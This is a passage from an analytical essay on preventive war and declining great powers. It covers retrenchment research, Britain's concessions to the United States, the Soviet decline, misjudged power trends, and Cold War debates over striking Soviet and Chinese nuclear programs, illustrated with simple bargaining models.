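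Six of the 15 retrenching states later regained their rank, and none of the other three did. This is weak evidence that retrenchment works. If retrenchment had no effect and six of the 18 states were going to recover anyway, there would still be about a 27 percent chance that all six were among the 15 that retrenched.

The war count is also hard to interpret. It includes wars that the rising state started, so there may have been fewer preventive wars than the range suggests. But the count may also miss some preventive wars. A state that fears being overtaken should attack before it happens, and if it wins, its rival may never overtake it, so the case never enters the list. MacDonald and Parent also leave out Germany's fear of decline in 1914, which is probably the most important case they could have missed. Zelikow (2019) points out in *Decline or Renewal?* that they left it out because it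 didn't fit their economic measure.

Their 2018 book has 16 cases instead of 18. According to Ma Xiangbo, a doctoral student at Peking University who reviewed it, they ranked nine great powers by their share of the group's combined GDP and measured how far a declining state's share fell in the five years after it lost its place. A fall of less than two percentage points is shallow, two to four is moderate, and more than four is deep. Ma (马, 2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, reports that their statistical tests broadly support the theory, except that Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987 were unusually belligerent. Neither started a preventive war. The totals of 11 to 15 and one to four come from the older list of 18 cases and don't apply to the 16.

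Zelikow would have preferred a list of the times when leaders actually debated their country's decline. He thinks that list might be three times as long and would still support the argument for retrenchment. But his own examples are mixed. While losing ground during the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it sought better relations with the United States. A longer list would probably contain more aggression as well as more restraint.

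### The argument against fighting decline

The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought that statesmen who had to choose between declining and fighting had mostly fought. MacDonald and Parent reply in *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) that war is usually a bad remedy for decline. A shallow decline isn't threatening enough to justify a war, and a deep one tends to come from social and economic weaknesses that defeating a rival won't fix. The rising state's growth may also stall, and the declining state still has its allies and an experienced military.

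They also doubt that retreating hurts a state's credibility much. They compare commitments to checks, which are worth something only if there is money in the account, so a state loses little credibility by withdrawing a promise it could no longer keep.

This argument is persuasive about states whose main problem is their own stagnation, but less so when the problem is one rival's rapid growth. Germany in 1914, for example, didn't need to fix any weakness of its own if it could break Russia's power. Ma makes the related criticism that the case studies concentrate on the form retrenchment took and don't establish when a declining state would choose retrenchment over preventive war.

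Another difficulty is that one state's successful retrenchment can help give another a motive for preventive war, as Russia's did for Germany after 1903. After defeat by Japan and a revolution at home, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Zelikow describes a remarkable recovery that brought Russia's national income to 97 percent of Britain's. In 1912 Russia began the military program that alarmed German commanders.

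### What Britain conceded to the United States

Britain is the declining power in six of the 16 cases. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) suggests that the results may therefore reflect British strategic habits more than the behavior of declining powers in general. The article also treats Britain's replacement by the United States as the only peaceful change of leading power in history.

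By 1895 the American economy had been larger than Britain's for about twenty years, although the Royal Navy was still far stronger than the US Navy. That July US Secretary of State Richard Olney demanded that Britain accept arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. In December President Cleveland asked Congress to fund a commission to determine the border, and implied that the United States would enforce the result. In January 1896 Salisbury's cabinet decided, against his own inclination, to negotiate.

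Britain accepted that the United States had a right to intervene in its quarrels with other countries in the Americas. It lost little territory, because the arbitrators eventually gave it most of the disputed land.

Britain's later concessions went further. An 1850 treaty barred Britain and the United States from taking exclusive control of a canal across Central America. In 1901 Britain gave up this restriction and left the United States free to build and fortify a canal alone. When Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts in 1902, Britain agreed to arbitration under American pressure. Early in 1903 the new prime minister, Arthur Balfour, publicly endorsed the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European expansion in the hemisphere. Later that year a six-member tribunal settled the Alaska-Canada border, and its one British judge voted with the three Americans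 against the two Canadians.

The canal is the strangest of these concessions in terms of bargaining theory. In Chadefaux's model, a rising state gives up some of its future strength to reassure its rival. Britain, the declining state, instead helped the United States grow stronger, since a canal would let the American fleet move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. British leaders would hardly have agreed to this if they had expected the United States to use that fleet against them.

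### Why war looked unattractive

Britain had many other worries. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, and the Admiralty measured its needs against their combined fleets. Russia was expanding toward northern China and, British officials feared, toward India. The Boer War in South Africa tied down much of the army from 1899 to 1902. Britain's share of world manufacturing had fallen from 22.9 percent in 1880 to 18.5 percent in 1900, and it was losing ground to several countries at once.

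A war with the United States would also have meant defending Canada, with about five million people and a border thousands of miles long, against a country of 76 million. The Royal Navy could have blockaded American ports, but it could not have stopped such a large economy from growing again afterwards. Salisbury wrote in 1902 that Britain might have reduced American power to a manageable size by intervening in the American Civil War, and that a nation doesn't get such a chance twice. He evidently understood the logic of preventive war and thought the time for it had passed forty years earlier.

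The two-period model gives the same result. Suppose Britain had a 0.5 chance of winning a war now and a 0.3 chance later, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. War now is then worth 0.8 to Britain. Waiting is worth 0.5 plus whatever share of the stake Britain keeps today, so it should attack only if the United States would leave it with less than 0.3 today. The United States was demanding far less than that would require, and Britain kept Canada and its Caribbean colonies.

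### Four explanations for British restraint

The nearer threat from Germany, the usual explanation for Britain's friendship with the United States, better explains why the friendship lasted than how it began. Germany passed its first big naval law in 1898, two years after the British cabinet gave way over Venezuela. The Kaiser's telegram of January 1896, congratulating the Boers on defeating a British-led raid, did anger the British public just as the cabinet was deciding what to do. But between 1898 and 1901 British ministers discussed an alliance with Germany, and in 1902 the two countries' navies blockaded Venezuela together.

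A better explanation is that Britain had too many rivals. This would explain why its concessions were so generous around 1900, when it was especially stretched. But it can't fully explain why Britain didn't start a preventive war, because Britain had also let the United States grow in the decades before 1895, when it was under less pressure elsewhere.

Canada's vulnerability could explain British restraint throughout that longer period. An American army could threaten Canada in any war, whatever was happening in Europe, so Britain always had much to lose by fighting. The same vulnerability could have been a reason to fight before the United States became strong enough to take Canada, but only if Britain could have won decisively or was sure that the United States meant to take it.

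Many people in Britain and the United States talked about a common "Anglo-Saxon" identity and described a war between the two countries as fratricidal. This talk was much more prominent after 1898, when Britain took a friendly line during America's war with Spain, than in 1895, when Congress cheered Cleveland's message. Shared language and ancestry also hadn't prevented war in 1775 or 1812. Identity probably helped ministers win support at home for the concessions and may have made American power seem less frightening, but it looks more like a contributing cause than the decisive one.

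Trade is the weakest of the four explanations. Britain relied on American wheat and cotton, and British investors owned a lot of American railroad stock, so a war would have been very expensive. But Britain and Germany were also major trading partners in 1914, and they still went to war.

The cost of defending Canada seems to best explain why there was no war, and the number of Britain's other rivals seems to best explain how much it conceded. Both outcomes depended on Americans wanting something that Britain could accept giving up. We can't know how much this mattered, because the United States never demanded Canada, so British leaders never had to decide whether to fight for it.

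### When rising states help declining ones

Joshua Shifrinson, another political scientist, argues in *Partnership or Predation?* (2020) that a rising state will generally support a declining power that can help it against other great powers, but has an incentive to weaken one that can't. Wohlforth (2020), in *Not Necessarily Done When You've Won*, summarizes the advice that a rising power should crush a declining rival, or at least weaken it, when it can do so without endangering itself.

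How a declining state is treated therefore also depends on how well it can defend itself. Weak states should get the most help if they are useful and the harshest treatment if they are not. After 1945, when Britain was weak and valuable as an ally against the Soviet Union, the United States lent it billions of dollars and included it in the Marshall Plan.

Shifrinson's theory helps explain how a declining state expects its rival to use its strength, a condition that Levy only lists. It also complicates the case for retrenchment, because if a state shares no powerful enemy with its rival, cutting its forces could invite the rival to take advantage of it. MacDonald and Parent found that rising states are not generally tempted to attack weakening ones, but a rising state can do a lot of damage without starting a war.

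Britain in the 1890s doesn't fit neatly. No other great power seriously threatened the United States, so it had limited use for Britain. The Americans did press for concessions, but fairly gently, perhaps because the Royal Navy was still formidable or because they already had most of what they wanted.

### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The Soviet decline is a better test of whether a state will hold back when its successor is an enemy. By the mid-1980s the Soviet economy had been slowing for years, and military spending was a heavy burden on it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. In December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, and by February 1989 the last Soviet soldiers had left Afghanistan. Later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. In 1990 he accepted a united Germany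 inside NATO, the alliance the Soviet Union had opposed for four decades.

It is odd, then, that the Soviet Union in 1987 is one of the two belligerent exceptions among the 16 cases. The use of GDP to rank states may be part of the problem. The American economy had been larger all along, so the Soviet Union can't have lost its place to the United States that year. The ranking therefore dates the Soviet decline by another country's growth, not by the rivalry with the United States, which Soviet leaders cared about most.

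The United States did not treat the declining Soviet Union especially gently. In Shifrinson's terms, it had little use for the Soviet Union as a counterweight to other powers, and it pushed harder once the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed. Reunified Germany's membership in NATO was a much larger loss for the Soviet Union than anything Britain had conceded in the Americas.

Nuclear weapons explain much of the restraint. A full-scale war would have destroyed the Soviet Union as surely in 1985 as in 1995, so it would have gained nothing by fighting early. Its arsenal also made retreat safer, because no one was likely to invade a country that could still retaliate. Ma suggests, however, that feeling secure behind nuclear weapons could make leaders more willing to take risks.

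Gorbachev's beliefs mattered too, and a different leader might have used force to keep Eastern Europe, but that would not have been a preventive war against the United States. Even the hard-liners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991 wanted to hold the Soviet Union together, not to attack its rival. In *Of ghosts and other spectres*, Fortmann and Haglund use how the Cold War ended to question whether power transitions must keep producing great wars. The Soviet case is good evidence that a deep decline relative to an enemy can be peaceful, but that evidence applies only to states with large nuclear arsenals.

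### Slow shifts and benign successors

One objection is that these states may have shown restraint because they declined slowly or because the states overtaking them had little wish to harm them. A state facing a fast-rising or hostile rival might behave differently.

Britain's decline was slow. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was already 50 percent more productive per worker than British industry in 1870 and about 100 percent more productive by the eve of the First World War, so the ratio between them grew by only about 0.7 percent a year. America's population was also growing much faster, but British governments still had decades to adjust.

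MacDonald and Parent have a partial answer, because they found that states retrenched *more* when they fell faster. States undergoing large declines also signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. But even their fast declines are slow by the standards of bargaining theory. Suppose a state's share of the great powers' output falls from 20 to 16 percent in five years, while its rival's rises from 16 to 20. That fall is on the border of what their book calls a deep decline. If we again assume that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output, the declining state's chance drops from 0.56 to 0.44, a much smaller drop than the two-period example requires for an attack. Most of these states therefore showed restraint in circumstances where the model would predict peace anyway.

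The evidence on hostile successors is more worrying. Lee chose his twelve power shifts from pairs in which the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in a region. Only two passed without war: Britain's decline relative to the United States and Russia's relative to Germany between 1870 and 1890. The declining state started the war in six cases and the rising state in four. War in ten of twelve cases is a far higher rate than MacDonald and Parent's one to four wars in 18, partly because Lee follows each pair for eight to 54 years and counts the First World War four times, for different pairs of countries.

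Still, his list shows that a declining state may hold back even when its successor isn't benign. In the four cases where the rising state attacked, Germany was overtaking France or Britain, before 1914 or before 1939. Germany was very hostile, and in the 1930s it rearmed within a few years, yet neither France nor Britain started a preventive war before Germany attacked. Their restraint counts against the idea that only a slow or friendly rise can keep a declining state from attacking.

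All six of the declining states in Lee's list that held back had attrition strategies, and so had no plan for a quick victory. All five with a maneuver strategy attacked. Even if some of those five chose that strategy because they already wanted war, the list includes no declining state that faced its main enemy, believed it could win quickly and without heavy losses, and stayed at peace.

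## How leaders have misread power trends

The bargaining models assume that leaders expect a shift in power, and most also assume that the leaders are right. But some governments that declined peacefully may not have noticed their decline, or may have thought it would soon reverse, and other governments may have gone to war over shifts that would not have happened. Either mistake makes it harder to infer leaders' incentives from what they did.

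### The Rhineland in 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometers of its east bank. In March 1936 Hitler sent a fairly small force west of the river. France's foreign minister, Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures". In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone says that France was willing to drive the Germans back if Britain would at least support it politically, and that Britain refused. After World War II, Churchill claimed no war had ever been easier to stop.

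In the 1930s, British leaders passed up what seems to have been an obvious chance for preventive war against Germany. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that these leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight Germany eventually, but thought that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favor by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. If so, they had good reason to delay a war until they had rearmed.

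In the two-period model, these beliefs can determine whether a state should attack. If war costs each side 0.1, a state whose chances of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 should attack. If British leaders instead thought that the allies' chances were 0.4 and would rise to 0.6, the left side of the inequality would be 0, below the threshold of 1, so they should not attack.

The British forecast was half right. By 1940 Britain had radar stations and modern fighters it had lacked in 1936, and it won the air battle that summer. But on land, Germany had already defeated France in six weeks.

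In *Correspondence*, Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) challenged Ripsman and Levy's account of British policy. *When states appease* instead emphasizes that Neville Chamberlain wanted to reduce the danger from Germany but had strong electoral reasons to spend money at home. This may explain the pace of rearmament, which he influenced as chancellor of the exchequer, but it explains the Rhineland decision less convincingly because he did not become prime minister until 1937.

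Silverstone concludes from the documents that British leaders didn't know what Hitler would do and feared that attacking would guarantee another great war. A consensus for confronting Germany formed only in late 1938. New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) reports that no prominent figure in Britain, not even Churchill, called for backing France in a preventive war in 1936. Silverstone also argues that British and French leaders feared that even a successful war would divide their publics and leave a political order that people saw as illegitimate. Levy thinks this argument is important but needs more evidence, both for 1936 and for other decisions.

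Ripsman and Levy argue that leaders expected a war and were delaying it while they prepared, whereas Silverstone argues that they were unsure one was coming. Some ministers may well have held the first view and others the second. Only the fear of an illegitimate peace would have kept a government from attacking if it was certain of both its decline and Hitler's plans.

Britain and France may also have misjudged Germany's strength at the time. HistoryNet, reviewing a book by historian Joseph Maiolo, reports that bad intelligence led Hitler's adversaries to overestimate the military machine he was building. Overestimating a rival's present strength makes an attack less likely. In the two-period model, an error about present strength matters twice as much as an equal error about future strength, because a victory today decides who gets the stake in both periods. A state whose actual chance of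 winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 stays at peace if it thinks its chance today is only 0.7, because the left side drops from 1.1 to 0.9.

### Iraq in 2003

Misreading a power trend leads to war when leaders overestimate how much stronger a rival will become. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher calls the American invasion of Iraq a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. Inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to revive it.

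Whether this was a misjudgment depends on how sure American leaders were. If they thought only that a program might exist, they could have judged the odds correctly and still fought a needless war, as in the theory of hidden programs.

Readers of Kocher's post disputed whether this describes the 2003 Iraq war. One commenter quotes the political scientist David Lake, who objected that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Another claims that the administration knew from a CIA source that Iraq had no such weapons, which would make the war simple aggression. A reply to that claim suggests that officials may have suspected the source was a double agent or trusted other evidence more.

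Lake's version best fits the idea of a misread trend, because in it leaders treated something false as nearly certain. But they may also have had a motive to believe it. Another commenter points out that several senior officials had urged President Clinton to attack Iraq in the late 1990s. People who want a war for other reasons will probably accept weak evidence of a growing threat more readily, so the fear could have been sincere without being the main cause of the war.

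Western intelligence had earlier made the opposite mistake about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country's nuclear program was much more advanced than outsiders had thought. Analysts who had missed that program had good reason to worry about missing another, and in 2002 they were too ready to conclude that Iraq had one.

### Germany's repeated alarms

Most forecasts that lead to war are hard to check, because the war changes what happens next. Two earlier German alarms are easier to check because Germany didn't act on them. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) describes how German generals twice pressed Chancellor Bismarck for a preventive war.

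The first alarm came in 1875, four years after Germany had defeated France. France had paid off its war indemnity early and was reorganizing its army. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff and uncle of the Moltke who held the post in 1914, calculated that the reorganization would quickly add 144,000 soldiers and give France 19 army corps to Germany's 18. He predicted that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that 100,000 more Germans would die in a war then than in one fought soon.

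In November 1887 Moltke and his deputy, Waldersee, called for an attack on Russia that winter. They told the emperor in a memorandum that Russia was undoubtedly "arming for immediate war". A senior diplomat wrote in his diary that the generals thought 1889 would be a particularly bad year for Germany.

Neither France nor Russia attacked. Germany stayed at peace with both until 1914, when it declared war on them. The military improvements that worried the German generals were real, since France had recovered quickly and Russia was building fortifications and railroads in Poland. But the generals misjudged what the two countries would do with their new strength. Silverstone says intelligence services are generally much better at measuring capabilities than at reading intentions.

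Bismarck agreed that Germany was becoming more vulnerable, and he accepted the generals' view that it could win a war if it fought soon. He still refused to attack both times, because he expected a victory to unite the rest of Europe against Germany. In 1875 the mere rumor of war had led the British prime minister, Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia. The two-period model omits this risk because it assumes that the winner takes everything and faces no new enemies.

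### Russian power before 1914

In *The Perception of Power* (1987), Wohlforth looked at how Russia's contemporaries perceived its power, while other scholars argued over whether an equal balance of power leads to war.

Russia looked weak after losing to Japan in 1905, but by 1914 many people in Germany and elsewhere expected it to become enormously strong. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the French that April that people in Britain would expect Russia's resources to exhaust Germany in a long war, even without British help. This belief in Russia's future strength made British help seem less urgent and made German commanders want to fight soon.

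Before the First World War, German commanders thought Russia would be too strong to fight in 1917. A smaller German force destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg in August 1914, and Russia's monarchy fell in 1917. But the monarchy fell after more than two and a half years of war, so its fall tells us little about how strong Russia would have been that year at peace, or whether the commanders had badly exaggerated the danger. A guest on the podcast 15 Minute History argues that war is the only real way to find out who has power. A government that starts a preventive war does find out how strong its rival is at the time, but it can no longer observe how strong the rival would have become without the war.

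### British and American estimates

Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) examines how British officials judged their country's strength between 1895 and 1905. The Admiralty counted battleships, the army calculated how many soldiers it would need to defend India, and politicians argued about the economy using trade figures. Nobody regularly combined these measures into one assessment. When Joseph Chamberlain began campaigning for tariffs in 1903 because he thought Britain was losing its industrial lead, his opponents could reply that total trade was still growing.

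A government still arguing about whether it is declining is unlikely to start a war to stop the decline. But Friedberg's findings don't fully explain British restraint toward the United States, because Salisbury recognized the growth of American power and regretted that Britain had not stopped it in the 1860s.

American estimates of the Soviet Union were wrong in both directions. The CIA thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. NSC 68, an April 1950 government assessment, then predicted that within four years the Soviet Union would have enough atomic weapons and bombers for a decisive attack and might be tempted to launch one by surprise. No attack came in those four years, though some officials and strategists, as New America recounts, had called for preventive war before they ended.

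In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, it lowered its estimate of launchers already deployed to between 10 and 25. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that for much of the following decade its forecasts were too low.

The Soviet economy is harder to use as a test, because even Moscow had few reliable figures. In the 1980s the CIA put Soviet output at roughly half of America's or a little more, which many economists later thought was too high. But the agency also reported that Soviet growth was slowing, so it was probably more accurate about the direction of the trend than about the economy's size.

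### Do the errors mostly run one way?

These cases suggest that analysts often overcorrect. They underrated Iraq's program before 1991 and then overrated it, while they first overrated Soviet missiles and later underrated them. In both cases, they may have been trying not to repeat their last mistake.

A handful of famous cases can't show which error is more common, though. People remember intelligence failures that led to a war or a great surprise, but few historians write about forecasts that were slightly wrong and changed nothing. Some forecasts can't be checked because governments acted on them. In 1994 US Defense Secretary William Perry warned that within two or three years North Korea would be producing a dozen bombs a year. An agreement that October froze its plutonium production, so nobody can tell whether he would have been right.

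The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about foreign affairs over several decades. Silverstone cites this work and says the experts did no better than chance, which is somewhat too pessimistic. Tetlock also found that some people forecast consistently better than others, but even they do best over short periods, and leaders weighing preventive war usually need to look years ahead.

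Exaggerated fears of decline will look common among preventive wars even if they aren't common in general. Suppose that 100 declining states would each have a 0.8 chance of winning today and a 0.5 chance tomorrow, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If they knew this, they would all stay at peace, because in the model a state attacks only if tomorrow's chance is below 0.4. But suppose half of them put tomorrow's chance at 0.35 and the other half at 0.65. Only the first half attack. Every state that went to war had exaggerated its decline, even though the errors across all 100 states average zero.

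### What peaceful declines can show

Leaders' errors also affect what we can learn from peaceful cases. In another invented example, 20 of 100 declining states face a power shift large enough to make war rational, and every leader who expects such a shift attacks.

| Quality of leaders' estimates | Large shifts noticed | Harmless shifts mistaken for large ones | Wars over real shifts | Needless wars | States at peace |
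|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Better | 18 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 18 | 1 | 81 |
| Alarmist | 18 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 18 | 20 | 62 |

The incentives are the same in every row. With poor estimates, 86 states stay at peace, but ten of them only because their leaders missed the shift. A historian who saw only the outcomes could easily conclude that those ten leaders were prudent. Better estimates prevent three needless wars but lead to eight more over real shifts, so the total number of wars rises from 14 to 19.

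The table leaves out any wars that better information would prevent by deterring arms programs. The example also assumes that every leader who sees a large shift in power will attack, but Bismarck saw his country's position getting worse, expected to win a war, and still refused to start one.

Past peace is good evidence of stable incentives only when leaders' papers show that they expected to decline and thought they could win if they fought soon. Bismarck's refusals to start a preventive war in 1875 and 1887 meet that test. If Ripsman and Levy are right, Britain's restraint over the Rhineland in 1936 does not, because British leaders expected their position to improve. They might have chosen differently if they had faced the same German buildup and expected to keep falling behind, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a government that doesn't expect to recover would behave.

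## Nuclear weapons and the decisions not to attack

Three cases from the early Cold War might pass the same test as Bismarck's refusals. The United States watched first the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons, and in 1969 the Soviet Union watched China's arsenal grow while Soviet and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other. Officials discussed an attack each time, but no government ordered one.

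The obvious explanation for not attacking, fear of nuclear retaliation, fits the earliest decisions badly. A rival close to its first bomb is about to become much more powerful all at once but can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the temptation to attack should be greatest then. It should fade once the rival has weapons that would survive an attack.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

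The United States was the only nuclear power until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and some prominent people wanted it to use that advantage. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who accepted the reasoning for a nuclear preventive war. Perkins finds in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of it between 1945 and 1948. According to the historian Gentile, the idea was also widespread in American military circles, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. The written record may therefore understate the support.

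The monopoly was less useful than it looks in hindsight. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and the Soviet army could have responded to an air attack by overrunning Western Europe. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The historian Holloway notes that the emergency war plan included that assumption. Because the CIA expected the monopoly to last until about 1953, no president faced what looked like a last chance to prevent a Soviet bomb.

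Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* shows that officials thought the American nuclear lead was losing its value, and that preventive war had more support than historians had assumed. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested that the country consider "a war of aggression for peace", as quoted in Time's *Background For War*. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had said he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Truman disowned such talk. VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006) quotes him as saying of war, "You don't prevent anything but peace".

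The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) also considered and rejected a preventive war. The report argued that a first atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces would still be able to dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

Trachtenberg also explains why the pressure peaked later. In late 1950, as Chinese troops drove American forces south in Korea, US commanders thought they were not ready for a general war but expected rearmament to make them much stronger within two or three years. Like Britain in 1936, they had a reason to wait. If there was a best moment to attack, it came around 1953, after American rearmament but before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs or the bombers to deliver them.

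The idea of preventive war got closest to the president in 1953 and 1954. *Preempt or Prevent*, a radio commentary by Gilbert, recalls that a committee under retired general James Doolittle recommended an ultimatum to the Soviet Union in 1953. In September that year, President Eisenhower wondered in a memo to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke a war deliberately. The army chief, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the country's principles.

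Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. His objection was partly moral, but it also fits Powell's version of the bargaining model, in which a war that would destroy half the stake is never worth starting. The security policy he approved around the start of 1955 rejected both preventive war and acts meant to provoke war. As far as the records show, nobody had begun preparing for a preventive war on a particular date.

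### China's program in 1963 and 1964

American officials came closer to planning an attack on China, though a much smaller one. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account. An adviser remembered President Kennedy saying that a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. Another official recalled him thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. A similar idea came up around a White House meeting in June 1963, according to the diary of the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, reproduced in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

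US military leaders had reservations about using force against China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from sabotage and blockade to conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general who signed the covering memo, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, since China might sign and then break its promise. He also warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

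The Soviet Union wouldn't cooperate. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May, and Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised it with Premier Khrushchev in July. Khrushchev replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

Planning continued without the Soviets. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed commando raids in September. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without being shot down, and said he didn't want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air attacks, but the plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

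Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the case against attacking. He argued in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states", because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. In April 1964 he warned that the United States might not know all the targets, that China would probably rebuild in four or five years with better defenses, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also expected a strike to do serious political damage. The one large benefit he saw was that India would lose its most immediate reason to build a bomb.

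His two arguments correspond to different terms in the two-period model. Suppose war costs each side 0.1. If the United States expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the left side of the inequality would be 1.1 and it should attack. If it expected a fall only to 0.85, as Johnson's view of the balance would suggest, the left side would be 0.75 and it should not. Some Defense Department officials expected something like the larger fall. The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* quotes a Pentagon report that said any serious conflict with a nuclear China could mean "a possible 100 million deaths".

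On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's top advisers recommended letting China test its bomb rather than launching an unprovoked, unilateral attack, and he agreed. They left open the possibility of approaching Moscow again, and of attacking if the United States found itself at war with China. Ten days later, however, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also running for reelection as the candidate of peace. China carried out the test on 16 October.

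A raid might well have failed to prevent China's first nuclear test. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, and the only plutonium reactor they thought they had found was at Baotou. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson thought that plant might never be finished, but it had been producing suitable uranium since January 1964.

Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as talk, and the historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy was really pressing for a strike. Burr and Richelson argue more convincingly that the planning was serious. It produced a target plan and a joint study group with Taiwan, but nobody approved an operation. The documents in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, also include a milder alternative, a State Department publicity program from 1962 that aimed to make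 a Chinese test look less impressive to the rest of Asia.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later it was the Soviet Union that asked the United States about attacking China. Soviet and Chinese forces had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969 and clashed again in Central Asia in August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

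Prebeck's study of preventive attack for the US Air Force's university counts this as a case in which the Soviet Union considered one. Burr and Richelson say only that Moscow threatened an attack and that its intent is unclear. There is little evidence about who wanted war. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that Defense Minister Grechko favored a massive nuclear attack. He said General Ogarkov objected that a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and that the Soviet Union would face an endless war there.

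China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had some bombers and medium-range missiles. Its small arsenal was probably vulnerable, but Soviet planners could hardly be certain of destroying all of it. They also had to worry about the United States. President Nixon told his advisers that August that it would not be in America's interest to see China smashed, although the journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack.

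The threat may have been a bluff. A government has little reason to ask a rival's diplomats about a surprise attack it is planning, but good reason to do so if it wants to frighten its neighbor into negotiating. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart in September, and border talks began in October. If the Soviet government was bluffing, the 1969 crisis is a case of successful coercion and is weak evidence about preventive war. Only better access to Soviet records could show how close the government came to attacking.

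### Secure second strike

None of the targets in these cases had a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do the attacker unacceptable damage. A nuclear-armed country whose bombers all sit on a few known airfields may lack this capability. States get it by hiding missiles in submarines, protecting them in hardened silos, moving them around, or keeping some bombers ready to take off. The first American submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960, and later that decade the Soviet Union had a force that could survive an attack.

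An attacker has to destroy nearly all of the target's weapons. The table gives the chance that at least one survives if each has the same chance of being destroyed, independently of the others.

| Weapons the target has | 90% chance of destroying each | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 200 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 87% |

In practice the chances aren't independent. If the target gets warning, it may launch everything, and if the attacker's spies have missed a base, everything there survives. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon adds that the defender can use decoys and that nobody can test a disarming attack in the real world. (He thinks these obstacles would remain even for an attacker with very advanced AI.)

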